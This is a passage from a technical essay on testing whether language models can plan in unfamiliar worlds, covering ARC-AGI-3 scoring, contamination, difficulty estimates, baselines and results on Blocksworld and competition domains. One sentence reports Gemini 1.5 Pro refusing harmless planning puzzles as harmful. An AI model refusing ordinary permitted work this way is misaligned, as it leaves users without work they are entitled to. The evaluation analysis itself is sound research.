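The foundation also believes that frontier models were trained, by accident or design, on enough ARC-like puzzles to cover the space the test puzzles came from, which would be more serious than familiarity with the format. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do this. A model generates new puzzles, attempts them, and keeps the solutions that an automatic check confirms. The developer trains the model on the reasoning behind those solutions and repeats the process, up to millions of puzzles. The only direct evidence that this happened is the colour-code trace, so it remains a plausible suspicion.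 Developers certainly do train on generated puzzles, though. An Nvidia team won the 2025 ARC competition with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using a small model, synthetic puzzles and further training during the test.

Even if a generator can produce more worlds than anyone could store, a system may see every combination of its mechanics in training. Suppose each world uses three mechanics from a list of 30. There are 4,060 combinations, so a million random training worlds contain each one about 246 times. With five mechanics per world, there are 142,506 combinations, and a million worlds contain each about seven times and miss fewer than one in a thousand. A newly generated world will have new names, a new layout and perhaps a new set of rules, but the system has almost certainly trained on its combination of mechanics. If the five mechanics come from a list of 100, however, there are about 75 million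 combinations, and a million worlds cover little more than 1% of them.

With any published generator, a system may have trained on the same kinds of worlds it is tested on. This risk applies to Reasoning Core, which is meant for training as well as testing. Such training doesn't prove that the system retrieves plans, because practice on millions of varied worlds is also a good way to learn a general planning procedure. But it does make it harder to tell from the test results whether the system is retrieving plans or using a general procedure.

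Private test sets are the usual defence. They protect the text, and also the structure as long as nobody outside can reconstruct it. They don't help with range if the private worlds come from the same source as the public ones. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 both had private sets, and the ARC Prize Foundation thinks training on generated puzzles succeeded because the private puzzles were similar to the public ones. Testing a commercial model over the internet also sends the questions to its developer, and the foundation acknowledges a small risk that they will leak.

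The ARC Prize Foundation gave ARC-AGI-3's private games different and deeper combinations of mechanics than the public games. But a lower score on the private games is hard to interpret, because they are also much harder for both people and models. Games that differ greatly from the public ones may also still resemble something else in the training data.

The foundation also excludes systems built specially for ARC-AGI-3 or trained on lookalike games from its official leaderboard. It can enforce this for the software around a model, because it supplies the prompt and gives the model no tools. It cannot inspect what a company trained its model on, and it promises only to discount such preparation "to the extent possible".

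Building a new generator is the strongest countermeasure, but it takes the most work. The new generator has to use different mechanics and combine them differently, since new names or a larger grid would leave the old range of worlds intact. It also becomes less useful once developers can see its output and imitate it. An option that takes less work is to keep a new generator private and compare a system's scores on its worlds with those on a published generator's worlds. If the worlds are equally hard and the system does much better on the published generator's, the gap roughly measures how much its success depends on practice with that generator. If the scores are about equal, either the system can plan in general or its training covered both.

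### How new a world should be

No generated world can be completely new, because every planning problem is familiar at some level of description. Lequen and colleagues show how to write movement around any network of points as a planning instance, with each point a fact and each connection an action. Conversely, solving any classical planning instance means finding a path through its state graph, and language models have certainly been trained on path-finding problems. Yet almost any generated world is new in its exact wording. A claim that a world is new is therefore informative only if it specifies what is new about it.

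A test of planning also has to rely on something the system already knows. In a stated-rules test, the system has to understand PDDL or English. In a discovered-rules test, it needs some expectations to guide its experiments. If any action could have any effect in any state, trying an action once would teach the system nothing about its effect in the next state.

People bring such expectations too. The ARC Prize Foundation tested its games on adults from the general public, many of whom have presumably played video games and learned that a game has levels, that pressing a key moves something, and that an odd-looking object is worth a visit. The foundation limits its games to basic ideas about objects, which psychologists call core knowledge, and the structure of the games may well be new to the players. But given what players already know about games, the foundation overstates the separation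 when it describes the result as a test of innate reasoning rather than acquired knowledge.

A new world should let the system use general knowledge about actions and objects, but not reuse a plan it already has. Familiarity can even help when the test pairs a domain the system already knows with a twin in which a rule has been changed. The designer then only has to check that the changed rule breaks the usual plan, and a validator can do this without access to the training data.

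## Setting difficulty, baselines and scores

A system may score lower in a new world because the rules are unfamiliar or because the problems are harder. Changing a domain usually changes the length of its plans, the number of actions to choose from and the amount of text to read. Any of these changes could lower the score of a system that plans well. To show that unfamiliarity caused a drop, a designer has to measure difficulty in a way that doesn't depend on names, then compare new problems with familiar ones that are equally hard.

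### Shortest plan length and h_add

The most common measure of structural difficulty is the length of the shortest plan, which is the fewest actions needed to get from the starting state to the goal. The three-block instance needs four. A designer can find this length by breadth-first search, which examines every state one action away from the start, then every state two actions away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The search becomes too slow in large worlds.

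A quicker method estimates the length from a simplified problem called the delete relaxation. Actions keep their preconditions and add effects but never delete anything, so a fact stays true once it has become true. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, used this idea to define an estimate called h_add. Every fact *f* gets a cost *g*(*f*), which is 0 if the fact holds at the start. Otherwise,

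*g*(*f*) = min [1 + Σ *g*(*r*)],

where the minimum is over all actions that add *f*, and the sum is over the preconditions *r* of the action. A program starts with a cost of 0 for the facts that hold and infinity for all others, then lowers the costs until nothing changes. The sum of the costs of the goal facts is h_add.

In the three-block instance, blue sits on orange and the goal is to have orange on blue:

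| Fact | Cheapest action that adds it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Orange clear | Unstack blue from orange (all preconditions hold) | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Holding orange | Pick up orange (needs orange clear) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Orange on blue | Stack orange on blue (needs holding orange) | 1 + 2 = 3 |

So h_add is 3, one less than the true length. The missing step is putting the blue block down. Lifting blue normally deletes the fact that the hand is empty, but the relaxation ignores that deletion, so the hand can pick up orange while still holding blue.

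The h_add estimate can also be too high, because it counts a shared step once for every fact that needs it. In the *p*-*q*-*r*-*s* world, h_add is 6, although the shortest plan has five steps. The shortest plan in that world's one-rule twin also has five steps, but its h_add is 5. h_add is therefore better for ranking instances within one domain than for matching instances from different domains, where the designer should use the actual plan length.

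Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested how well several estimates rank instances by shortest plan length. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the instances in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. They also tried estimators that learn from other domains, so they held out three domains for testing. (h_add itself needs no training.)

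| Estimate | Blocksworld | Logistics | Mystery Blocksworld | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_add | 0.894 | 0.976 | 0.923 | 0.931 |
| A language model's rating | 0.845 | 0.909 | 0.723 | 0.826 |
| Number of goal facts | 0.764 | 0.969 | 0.673 | 0.802 |
| Number of objects | 0.764 | 0.544 | 0.662 | 0.657 |

The language model, Qwen 2.5-72B, was given 20 solved examples from other domains and rated the difficulty of 60 instances from each test domain. Its ratings were least accurate on Mystery Blocksworld, where the names are meaningless. If the names caused this, the ratings mix difficulty with unfamiliarity, which a designer needs to avoid. h_add would not have this problem because it doesn't use the names.

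The impressive figure of 0.931 has a narrower basis than it seems to. Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld have the same structure, so the three domains amount to two. In Logistics, h_add was just a multiple of the number of unmet goals, because every parcel reached its destination at the same stage of the relaxed problem. Debnath and colleagues also included only instances that breadth-first search could solve within 12 steps and 5,000 states, which left 126 of the 200 Blocksworld instances. The study therefore doesn't show how well h_add works where search fails, which is where a designer would most like to use it. They also didn't report results for h_add in three domains that they had written from scratch, where the number of goal facts had correlations from 0.310 to 0.856.

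They also computed a slightly different quantity, in which a fact's value is the stage at which it first appears when all possible actions are applied at once. An action with several preconditions can therefore be applied as soon as the last of them has appeared. Bonet and Geffner's version adds up the values of the preconditions. Both versions give 3 for the three blocks, but for the *p*-*q*-*r*-*s* world the staged version gives 5 instead of 6. *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2024) also defines h_add in the staged way, so anyone comparing published values has to check the definition.

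Even exact plan length is an incomplete measure of difficulty, because it captures how deep the solution lies but not how many wrong turns lead away from it. In a sample of 60 Blocksworld instances, Debnath and colleagues found a correlation of 0.916 between the number of blocks and the number of states a more informed search had to process, which was stronger than the correlation between the number of blocks and plan length. A designer should therefore record search size as well as plan length.

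### Baselines

Random play shows whether a win requires any understanding. *ARC-AGI-3* allows at most one random win in 10,000 attempts. The *p*-*q*-*r*-*s* world far exceeds that limit, because a player choosing at random among three actions finds the five-step plan on average once in 3⁵ = 243 attempts. If only one plan works, a world with three actions needs a plan of at least nine steps to meet the limit, because 3⁸ is 6,561 and 3⁹ is 19,683.

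The random player should also get the same allowances as the system under test. If illegal actions in the *p*-*q*-*r*-*s* world do nothing and the random player has 25 moves instead of five, it wins 84% of the time. A designer who quoted the figure of 1 in 243 but gave a language model 25 moves would greatly overestimate what a win shows.

A program that explores systematically is a stronger baseline than a random one and needs hardly more understanding of the game. A language model that scores lower than such a program shows little evidence of planning. In a 2025 preview competition for ARC-AGI-3, the winning entry scored 12.58% on hidden games with a neural network that learned which actions would change the screen. The runner-up scored 6.71% by keeping a graph of the states it had seen. The ARC Prize Foundation describes both as exploring as much as possible to try to find a win by chance.

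A classical planner's success rules out another explanation, that the instance has no solution or the written rules are incomplete, because the planner knows only what is in the domain and task files. Its success rate is often uninformative, though. In one comparison, Debnath and colleagues' planner solved 100% of the instances because they had kept only instances that search could solve. The time it took or the number of states it examined would have been better measures of difficulty.

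When the rules are hidden, the designer also needs human testers who have never seen the game. ARC-AGI-3 used ten per game and required at least two of them to complete every level. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people received the same opening instruction and list of available actions as the models. Otherwise, a human advantage might come from better instructions.

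ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. The published results for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. Everyone who tried one of these games solved it, but only two of 14 people solved another. The private games are harder. Ten testers are enough to screen out most games that almost nobody can solve, but a game that only one person in twenty can solve would still pass about 9% of the time.

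The most direct baseline for testing plan retrieval is a familiar domain of equal difficulty. If a system fails on ten-step plans in a new domain, the designer needs to know whether it can produce ten-step plans in any domain. Each new instance should have a familiar counterpart with the same shortest plan length and a similar number of objects, legal actions and words in the prompt. Renaming, as in Debnath and colleagues' experiment with 40 Blocksworld instances, matches the structure perfectly but changes only the names. For changed rules, one-rule twins are the closest equivalent.

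Matching domains on plan length alone is not enough. Debnath and colleagues tested four language models on 40 instances of each domain. Qwen 2.5-14B and Gemma2-9B solved 40% of the Blocksworld instances, but no model solved any Logistics instances. Both domains are old and well known, and the median plan lengths were four and five among the instances that breadth-first search solved. A zero from every model could also come from a fault in the prompt or the scoring, which a designer should check for before accepting the result. If two familiar domains can differ by 40 points, a similar gap between a new domain and one familiar domain doesn't show that novelty caused it. The designer needs several familiar domains to see how much scores normally vary.

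The choice of instances within a domain can matter just as much. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 67.5% of the 40 Blocksworld instances in the renaming experiment before any renaming, but only 30% of those in the comparison of four models. The renaming experiment used only instances that breadth-first search had solved, and the other set may have included problems that need longer plans. Scores are therefore hard to compare unless the distribution of plan lengths is reported.

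### Validity or efficiency

The simplest score is the percentage of plans that the validator accepts, whatever their length. The alternative is to score efficiency by comparing the number of steps in a plan with the number in the shortest plan or the number that people need. For example, GPT-4's valid six-step plan for a four-step Blocksworld problem would get 4/6 = 67% for efficiency, or 44% if the scorer squares the ratio.

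For a stated-rules test, validity is usually a better main score than plan length, because a system can work out a plan from the rules without finding the shortest one. In the first round of a 1998 competition, Bonet and Geffner's planner HSP, which uses h_add to choose its next step, solved 82 of 140 problems, against 63 or 64 for each of its three rivals. Its plans were often longer, but the extra steps don't suggest that it was recalling plans. Length does matter when a changed rule creates a shortcut without breaking the old plan.

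Efficiency is more useful when the rules are hidden and the system can keep trying. The random player that wins the *p*-*q*-*r*-*s* world 84% of the time within 25 moves looks quite capable when scored on validity. If each win instead scores (5 / number of moves)² and each loss scores 0, its average falls to 13%.

A low efficiency score doesn't show whether the system explored badly or planned badly. *ARC-AGI-3* compares human players' first attempts with the fewest moves needed by someone who already knows the game, which gives a rough idea of how many moves exploration adds. A similar check would be to have the system replay a level after winning it.

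ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency in actions, so it doesn't count reasoning, tool calls or retries inside the model, as long as they leave the game unchanged. A model could therefore search through millions of imagined moves and still get full marks. This is reasonable for a test of planning, since such a search is planning, but the score doesn't reflect the cost of a run, which ARC Prize plots separately.

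### How ARC-AGI-3 calculates its score

ARC-AGI-3 scores each level by comparing the number of actions the AI takes, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*. The paper gives the level score as

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the score is (10/100)² = 1%. If it takes 20, the score is 25%. The ARC Prize Foundation squares the ratio so that even moderate inefficiency lowers the score sharply. Without squaring, an AI that needed twice as many actions as people would score 50%.

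The score for a game is an average of its level scores, weighted by level number so that later levels count more. With five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A level that the AI doesn't complete scores 0. The game score is also capped at the completed levels' share of the total weight, so an AI that completes only the first four of five levels can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays. The final result is the average over all games.

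The same score can therefore describe very different performances. An AI that completes the first three of five levels as efficiently as people scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%, though it may be unable to solve the other two. An AI that completes all five with 58% more actions than people also scores 40%. This difference matters far more than the score for judging whether a system can plan, so a designer who uses the formula should also report the number of completed levels.

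The published rules give two different maximum scores for a level. In the equation, the cap of 1.15 applies before squaring, so a level can score up to 1.15² = 132%, but the paper's text gives a maximum of 115%. The current documentation, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, squares the ratio and caps a level's score at 1.15, which agrees with the text. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists no scoring change after 14 April 2026, when the cap rose from 1.0 to 1.15.

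The difference matters only when very efficient play on some levels makes up for poor play on others. Suppose an AI earns the maximum on the first four of five levels. On the last level, it could use 68% more actions than people and still score 100% for the game under the equation, but only 20% more under the documented rule.

The same update changed the human baseline. Until then, the baseline was the second-best player's performance on each level, and ARC Prize found that one lucky early choice could decide whether anyone else matched it. The baseline is now the upper median of the people who completed the level, so if four people completed it, the third-best performance is the baseline. ARC Prize estimates that the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

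Each level's baseline excludes people who failed the level. momom2, a critic on an online forum, objects to this and describes the score as close to a pass-or-fail measure of whether an AI matches the best human. The objection to the baseline is fair. In one public game, only two of 12 people completed every level, so the slower of those two sets the baseline for the final level, and most testers would score well below 100%. A proper comparison would apply the formula to every human attempt, including the failures, and ARC Prize has published the replays needed to do this for the public games. The pass-or-fail description is exaggerated, because an AI that needs 50% more actions than the baseline still gets 44%, and the baseline no longer comes from one of the best players.

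ARC Prize also stops an AI that has used five times the human baseline on a level. The example of an AI taking 100 actions where people take 10 can't occur in such a run, because the AI would have to stop after 50 actions and would score 0. The paper calls the limit's effect negligible because a level completed beyond it would score less than 4%. That is true for a strong system, but the best model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. Without the limit, a model that finished every level with six to ten times as many actions as people would have scored 1% to 3%, so the limit could hide most of what a low-scoring system can do.

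### How many domains a test needs

A generator can produce hundreds of instances of one domain in seconds, which makes it easy to run a large test that provides little evidence about performance in new domains in general. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), for example, a small language model failed on all 500 instances, which came from only two unseen domains.

If a system succeeds on a proportion *q* of cases, the probability that it fails on *n* independent cases in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The largest *q* that still gives this outcome a probability of at least 5% is

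*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 500 instances this bound is 0.6%, so the model can solve hardly any instances of those two domains. The claim about new domains rests on *n* = 2, which gives a bound of 78%. A model that could handle 78% of all domains would still fail on both of two randomly chosen ones about one time in twenty. The study warns against generalizing because it used only two domains and one small model.

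Success on a few domains leaves just as much doubt. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) held out four of its eleven domains and reported that success rates on them stayed within about eight percentage points of those on familiar domains. Even if all four count as successes, a method that works on only 47% of domains would succeed on all four about one time in twenty.

| Domains tested | If all fail, the system may still handle up to | If all succeed, the system may still handle only |
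|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 22% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 30 | 10% | 90% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |

These bounds assume that the designer drew the domains independently and at random from some population, and decided in advance what counts as success on a domain, such as solving half the instances. Hand-picked domains don't satisfy the first assumption, and neither do disguised variants, so Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld should count as one domain if the question is about rules. Domains from a single generator may be independent draws, but then the result applies only to the kind of world that generator produces.

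Extra instances make an average score more precise, but they help less than extra domains because instances of one domain tend to succeed or fail together. For example, a system might solve 40% of the instances in half of all domains and none in the other half, roughly the contrast between Blocksworld and Logistics above. An average over 500 instances from two such domains is then about as precise as an average over eight independent instances.

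A similar calculation gives a sensible number of domains. Assume that a system solves half of all instances on average and that its success rate varies between domains with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With 500 instances to spend, the standard error of its average score depends on how the designer divides them:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 2 domains, 250 instances each | 18 points |
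| 25 domains, 20 instances each | 5 points |
| 500 domains, 1 instance each | 2 points |

The last design is the most precise and is practical when a program makes and filters the domains, but it can't show which domains a system handles. If someone has to write or check every domain, 25 to 30 domains with about 20 instances each are a reasonable compromise. If a system failed on all of them, that would rule out success on more than about a tenth of domains. Twenty instances also give a rough idea of the success rate within each domain, though a system that solves 14% of a domain's instances will fail on all 20 about one time in twenty.

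A comparison between familiar domains and their altered twins needs about the same number. Each pair of domains provides one observation, the difference between its two scores. If these differences have a standard deviation of 25 points, it takes about 24 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an average drop of 15 points at the usual 5% significance level. The true spread could easily be larger, so the designer should estimate it in a small pilot study first.

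To calculate confidence intervals, evaluators should resample whole domains, with all their instances, instead of individual instances. Resampling individual instances would treat 500 attempts at two domains as 500 independent pieces of evidence and make the interval much too narrow.

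## Results when the rules are stated

Most tests that state the rules use old domains with new instances, new names or both, so they belong on the two lowest rungs of the novelty ladder. On these tests, language models went from solving almost nothing in 2023 to matching the best classical planners in 2026. There is much less evidence about unfamiliar rules, and most of it comes from small models.

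### Blocksworld from GPT-3 to o1

Early scores were very low. For *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave ordinary Blocksworld problems to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and to BLOOM, an open model. The prompts stated the rules and included a few solved examples, yet only about 3% of the plans were legal and reached the goal. People did much better on the same tasks.

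By 2024, language models could solve many Blocksworld problems, but only with the original names. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on PlanBench's 600 instances, which have three to five blocks. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved the most, 62.6%. In Mystery Blocksworld, which changes the names, no model reached 5%. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer because it flagged the request as harmful, so misleading words can cause failures unrelated to planning.

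The few successes on Mystery Blocksworld depended heavily on having a worked example in the prompt. GPT-4 solved 26 instances with the example and only one without it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 19 and zero. These models may simply have copied the example.

OpenAI's o1-preview did far better. It was one of the company's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it and the smaller o1-mini on the same 600 instances, without a worked example:

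| Names | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% | 56.6% |
| Misleading words (Mystery Blocksworld) | 52.8% | 19.1% |
| Fresh random strings | 37.3% | 3.5% |

Adding a worked example to the Mystery Blocksworld prompt lowered o1-preview's score to 41.6%. This means o1-preview didn't depend on copying the example, although GPT-4 may have done so.

Mystery Blocksworld had been public for about two years, so it could have been in o1-preview's training data. Valmeekam and colleagues made the version with random strings to test for this. The lower score on that version is hard to interpret, because they also switched the prompt from English to PDDL. Still, o1-preview solved more than a third of the instances with names that could not have been in that data, while earlier models had solved none. The pattern was similar in Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver parcels. Random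 names lowered o1-preview's score there from 94% to 52% on 200 instances.

Larger problems were difficult for o1-preview even with the original names. It solved 97.8% of the original Blocksworld instances, but only 23.6% of 110 instances with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. A constant error rate per step can't explain such a large fall. Every original instance needs at least two steps, so if the rate were constant, o1-preview would have to get each step right at least 98.9% of the time, and it would complete a 40-step plan at least 64% of the time. The error rate per step must therefore have risen as the problems grew. This fits limited inference, since more blocks mean more facts to track.

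Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether o1-preview would notice an impossible goal. They made the goals of 100 instances unachievable by adding one condition to each, such as requiring a block to sit directly on two others. With the original names, the model recognised 27% of these goals as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19%, and wrote a full plan for 54%. With random strings, it wrote a full plan for 79% and also declared 11.5% of the solvable instances impossible. A solver that worked backwards from the whole goal should usually have found the contradiction. A model that adapts a stored plan might easily miss it, but so might a model that reasons well and assumes every question has an answer.

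### Frontier models in eight competition domains

Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test. Some of their plans need more than a thousand steps, while PlanBench's Blocksworld plans need at most 16. In the 2026 version of their study, they gave seven language models the same 360 new instances, 45 from each of eight competition domains. Each model had one attempt per instance and could not use tools, and the validator VAL checked every plan. They also ran classical planners, each with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per instance. The best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 instances, and LAMA, a common baseline in earlier studies of language models, solved 204.

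GPT-3.5 solved none of the instances. GPT-4.1 solved 20 with the original names, but none once random strings replaced them. The other five models did much better. The table shows how many instances each solved with the original names and with random strings, split between the four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro identified from their structure (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) and the four it did not.

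| Model | All eight domains | Domains Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised | Other four domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 → 93 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |
| GPT-5 | 205 → 152 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 → 142 | 63 → 56 | 98 → 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 → 203 | 105 → 91 | 128 → 112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 → 231 | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more instances than the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, with the original names and three fewer without them. Its lead with the original names came from two domains, Childsnack and Spanner. Childsnack involves making and serving sandwiches to children, some of whom have allergies, and Spanner involves collecting spanners and tightening nuts. Gemini solved 89 of the 90 instances in these domains, while Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 and Gemini solved 156. Corrêa and colleagues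 note that language models do especially well where plans repeat the same pattern of actions, as in Childsnack and Spanner. A short template, repeated for each child or nut, would cover most of such a plan.

Plan length can be misleading for the same reason. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps in Miconic, where a lift carries passengers between floors. Completing such a long plan without an illegal step is impressive. But a lift that serves 430 passengers one at a time, with four actions for each, needs 1,720 steps, and such a plan requires careful bookkeeping but very little search.

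Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 7% of the instances it had solved in the recognised domains and 5% of those it had solved in the others. Corrêa and colleagues conclude from these similar losses that it does more than recall known domains.

The other models' results weaken this argument. DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% of its solved instances in the four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised and 24% in the other four. GPT-5 lost 41% and 17%. The recognised domains may be much harder without their names, in which case Gemini might have lost more there if it hadn't recognised them. Or they may simply be harder with any names, so that a small loss of reliability makes a weaker model fail many instances. Some of the differences are probably noise, since Gemini solved 30 Transport instances with the original names and 34 with random strings.

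Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more reasoning when the names were random. It sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have caused some of its failures. The longer reasoning is consistent with limited inference, since meaningless names are harder to keep track of. A model would also be expected to reason for longer if it had to work out which familiar domain it was facing before it could use a known method.

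These results count strongly against recall of whole plans, because the instances were new and often very large. They also count against templates that depend on words, because Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 instances that had no meaningful names. But they can't rule out templates that depend on structure, because all eight rule sets were public when the models were developed and renaming didn't change the rules' structure. A template for Blocksworld and a general planning procedure would both produce valid plans here. Corrêa and colleagues found both domain-specific methods and general problem-solving techniques in the model's written reasoning.

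### How much the names matter

To measure the effect of names, Debnath and colleagues took 40 Blocksworld instances and replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the action and predicate names with meaningless ones. They tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model much weaker than those above.

| Names replaced | Valid plans | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 52–80% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 47–76% |
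| 50% | 47.5% | 33–63% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 24–53% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 26–55% |

The model attempted a plan every time, so refusals can't explain the drop. It wrote more malformed actions and more actions that were illegal at that point in the plan. If the domain file calls stacking "act3" and the model writes "stack", it is probably relying on Blocksworld from its training data. The validator already rejects names that aren't in the renamed domain, so anyone repeating the experiment could easily count these errors separately.

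The 40 instances are enough to make the overall fall fairly convincing, but too few to establish differences between neighbouring levels. The result also doesn't hold consistently across samples and models. When Debnath and colleagues gave the same model separate sets of 40 instances, it solved 30% in Blocksworld and 35% in Mystery Blocksworld. Qwen 2.5-14B, a smaller model of the same family, fell from 40% to zero, while Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 40% to 27.5%. Because the two sets contained different instances, these comparisons are less reliable than the gradual renaming, but they suggest that sensitivity to names varies greatly between models.

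Meaningless names sometimes even help. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write Python programs, instead of individual plans, for ten competition domains. Some programs were policies, which choose the next action in any state. Others were heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal and guide an ordinary search. The researchers tested each program on 90 instances, most much larger than the examples in the prompt.

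With heuristics, replacing meaningful names with symbols such as "p2" and "o1" raised the number of solved instances by at least three in three domains and lowered it by at least three in two. With policies, the change helped in one domain and hurt in two (Blocksworld and Satellite). In Ferry, Miconic and Spanner, policies that the models wrote without meaningful names still solved all 90 instances.

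Chen and colleagues regard this as a challenge to the view that language models depend on the meanings of words and on memorised solutions. The result does show that a model can write a working program for a domain without meaningful names. But it does not contradict the other renaming experiments, because the procedure hides many failures. Three models each wrote ten candidate programs of each kind for every domain, and the researchers kept the one that did best on ten small training problems. Suppose a model writes a good program 20% of the time with the original names and 10% of the time without them. The chance of getting at least one good program out of 30 falls only from 99.9% to 96%. Renaming could therefore halve a model's success rate and hardly change the final score.

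The programs also perform a different task, because a policy that solves 90 Blocksworld instances is a recipe for the whole domain. A model that already knows the usual recipe only has to express it in code. With the original names, the policies solved every instance in six domains but none in Floortile or Sokoban, which are puzzles with awkward constraints, so a model can write a useless recipe even for a familiar domain. Replacing the names with symbols tests whether the model can find a recipe without helpful words, but all ten sets of rules were already public.

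### Domains held out of fine-tuning

Researchers can test a model on worlds that are newer to it by controlling its training. For *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, they further trained Qwen-3-1.7B, a small open model, on 40,000 examples from ten competition domains. Each example contained the domain file, an instance and a valid plan. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new instances from the same domains. It solved none of the 500 instances from Rover and Briefcase, two domains left out of this training.

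The researchers tried three changes to find out why:

| Training | Familiar domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 0% |
| New meaningless names in every example | 71.4% | 0% |
| Shorter format for plans | 72.2% | 0% |
| Rewards from a validator | 78.1% | 0% |

For the second version, they gave every training example its own set of meaningless names, so that the model couldn't associate a word with an action across examples. They introduced the new names gradually and renamed the test instances too. The third version removed time stamps and brackets from the plans without changing the actions. For the last version, the model had a short period of ordinary training and then wrote its own plans, which VAL checked. A plan that reached the goal received a reward of 1, a legal plan that missed it received 0.1, and a plan with an illegal action received -0.1. Since any valid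 plan received the full reward, the model no longer had to imitate a particular solution.

The version with meaningless names solved 71.4% of the instances in familiar domains, including all 100 in Blocksworld, even though each instance had its own names, but it solved none in new domains. A model can therefore do well on obfuscation tests by learning to recognise a domain's structure under any names, without learning to plan from unfamiliar rules. This does not show that Gemini 3.1 Pro works the same way, but Gemini's success with random strings is not enough to rule it out.

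The model failed on Rover and Briefcase in an unexpected way. Its plans were mostly in the right format and contained relatively few illegal actions, but they tended to loop or wander without getting closer to the goal. The model had apparently learned to use the preconditions of unfamiliar actions well enough to stay mostly within the rules, but not to choose actions for their effects. Simple template recall would instead produce old plans that break when a rule differs.

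Scores in individual domains were less stable than the averages suggest. With standard training, the Blocksworld score was 96% after the first pass through the data, 50% after the second and 90% after the third. The shorter format reduced the Blocksworld score to 4%, and meaningless names reduced the score in another domain, Maintenance, from 98% to zero. Each figure comes from a single run with 100 instances, so some of these swings may be due to chance in training. The result on the two new domains was much more consistent, with a score of zero in all four versions, but two domains are too few to establish how the model would do on new domains in general.

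Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, found a similar gap in the narrower skill of predicting what one action does. They used a language model to turn descriptions of a state and an action into lists of numbers. A small network then predicted the numbers for the next state, and a program ranked 128 candidate states by how closely they matched the prediction. The score was the percentage of cases in which the correct state ranked in the top five, which would happen 3.9% of the time by chance.

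With Llama 3.3 70B as the language model, the network scored 99.7% on other actions from its training instances, 54.6% on new instances of a familiar domain, and 6.6% on new domains. Shlomi and colleagues varied how they represented the states and concluded that the main limit was the language model's numerical representations, which training did not change, rather than the network that made the predictions.

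This is weaker evidence about planning than it appears from the figures. The system predicts single steps and leaves the choice of actions to a separate search program. It apparently also receives the problem, the goal, the current facts and the name of the action, but not the action's preconditions and effects. If so, it has to learn what each action does from examples. In a new domain it has no examples, and even a person would have to guess from the names. The study shows that this kind of learned prediction doesn't transfer, but it doesn't test whether a model can apply rules it has just read.

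### Why small models don't settle the question for large ones

The fine-tuned Qwen model differs from a frontier model in how it produces a plan, as well as in size. It learned to return a plan directly from the two files, with at most 2,048 tokens of output. Gemini 3.1 Pro could write up to 65,536 tokens of reasoning, so it could list the current facts, try an action and revise it. A model that has to choose each action immediately may fail at search even if it has learned something about how to search.

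The small model was also trained on only ten domains, which the researchers suggest may be too few to make a general procedure more useful than a separate method for each domain. A frontier model's training probably covers far more kinds of problem, including mathematics and programming, and some of what it learns there may help with planning. The small model also started out much weaker. The original Qwen model earned rewards so rarely that the researchers couldn't train it with rewards alone. They first had to teach it to imitate plans, which may have encouraged it to learn the patterns of particular domains.

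Another reason for caution is that GPT-4.1 solved none of Corrêa and colleagues' instances with random strings, while GPT-5 solved 152. GPT-4.1's failure did not mean that language models in general can't plan without familiar names. A small model's zero on new rules may be an equally poor guide to what larger models can do.

The small model, Qwen, scored 82.9%, which looked like general planning ability until the researchers tested it on Rover and Briefcase, two domains outside its training. The frontier models tested by Corrêa and colleagues may have the same limitation, since every domain in those tests could have been part of their training. To rule this out, a tester would have to give a frontier model rules from outside its training.

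### Randomly sampled and invented rules

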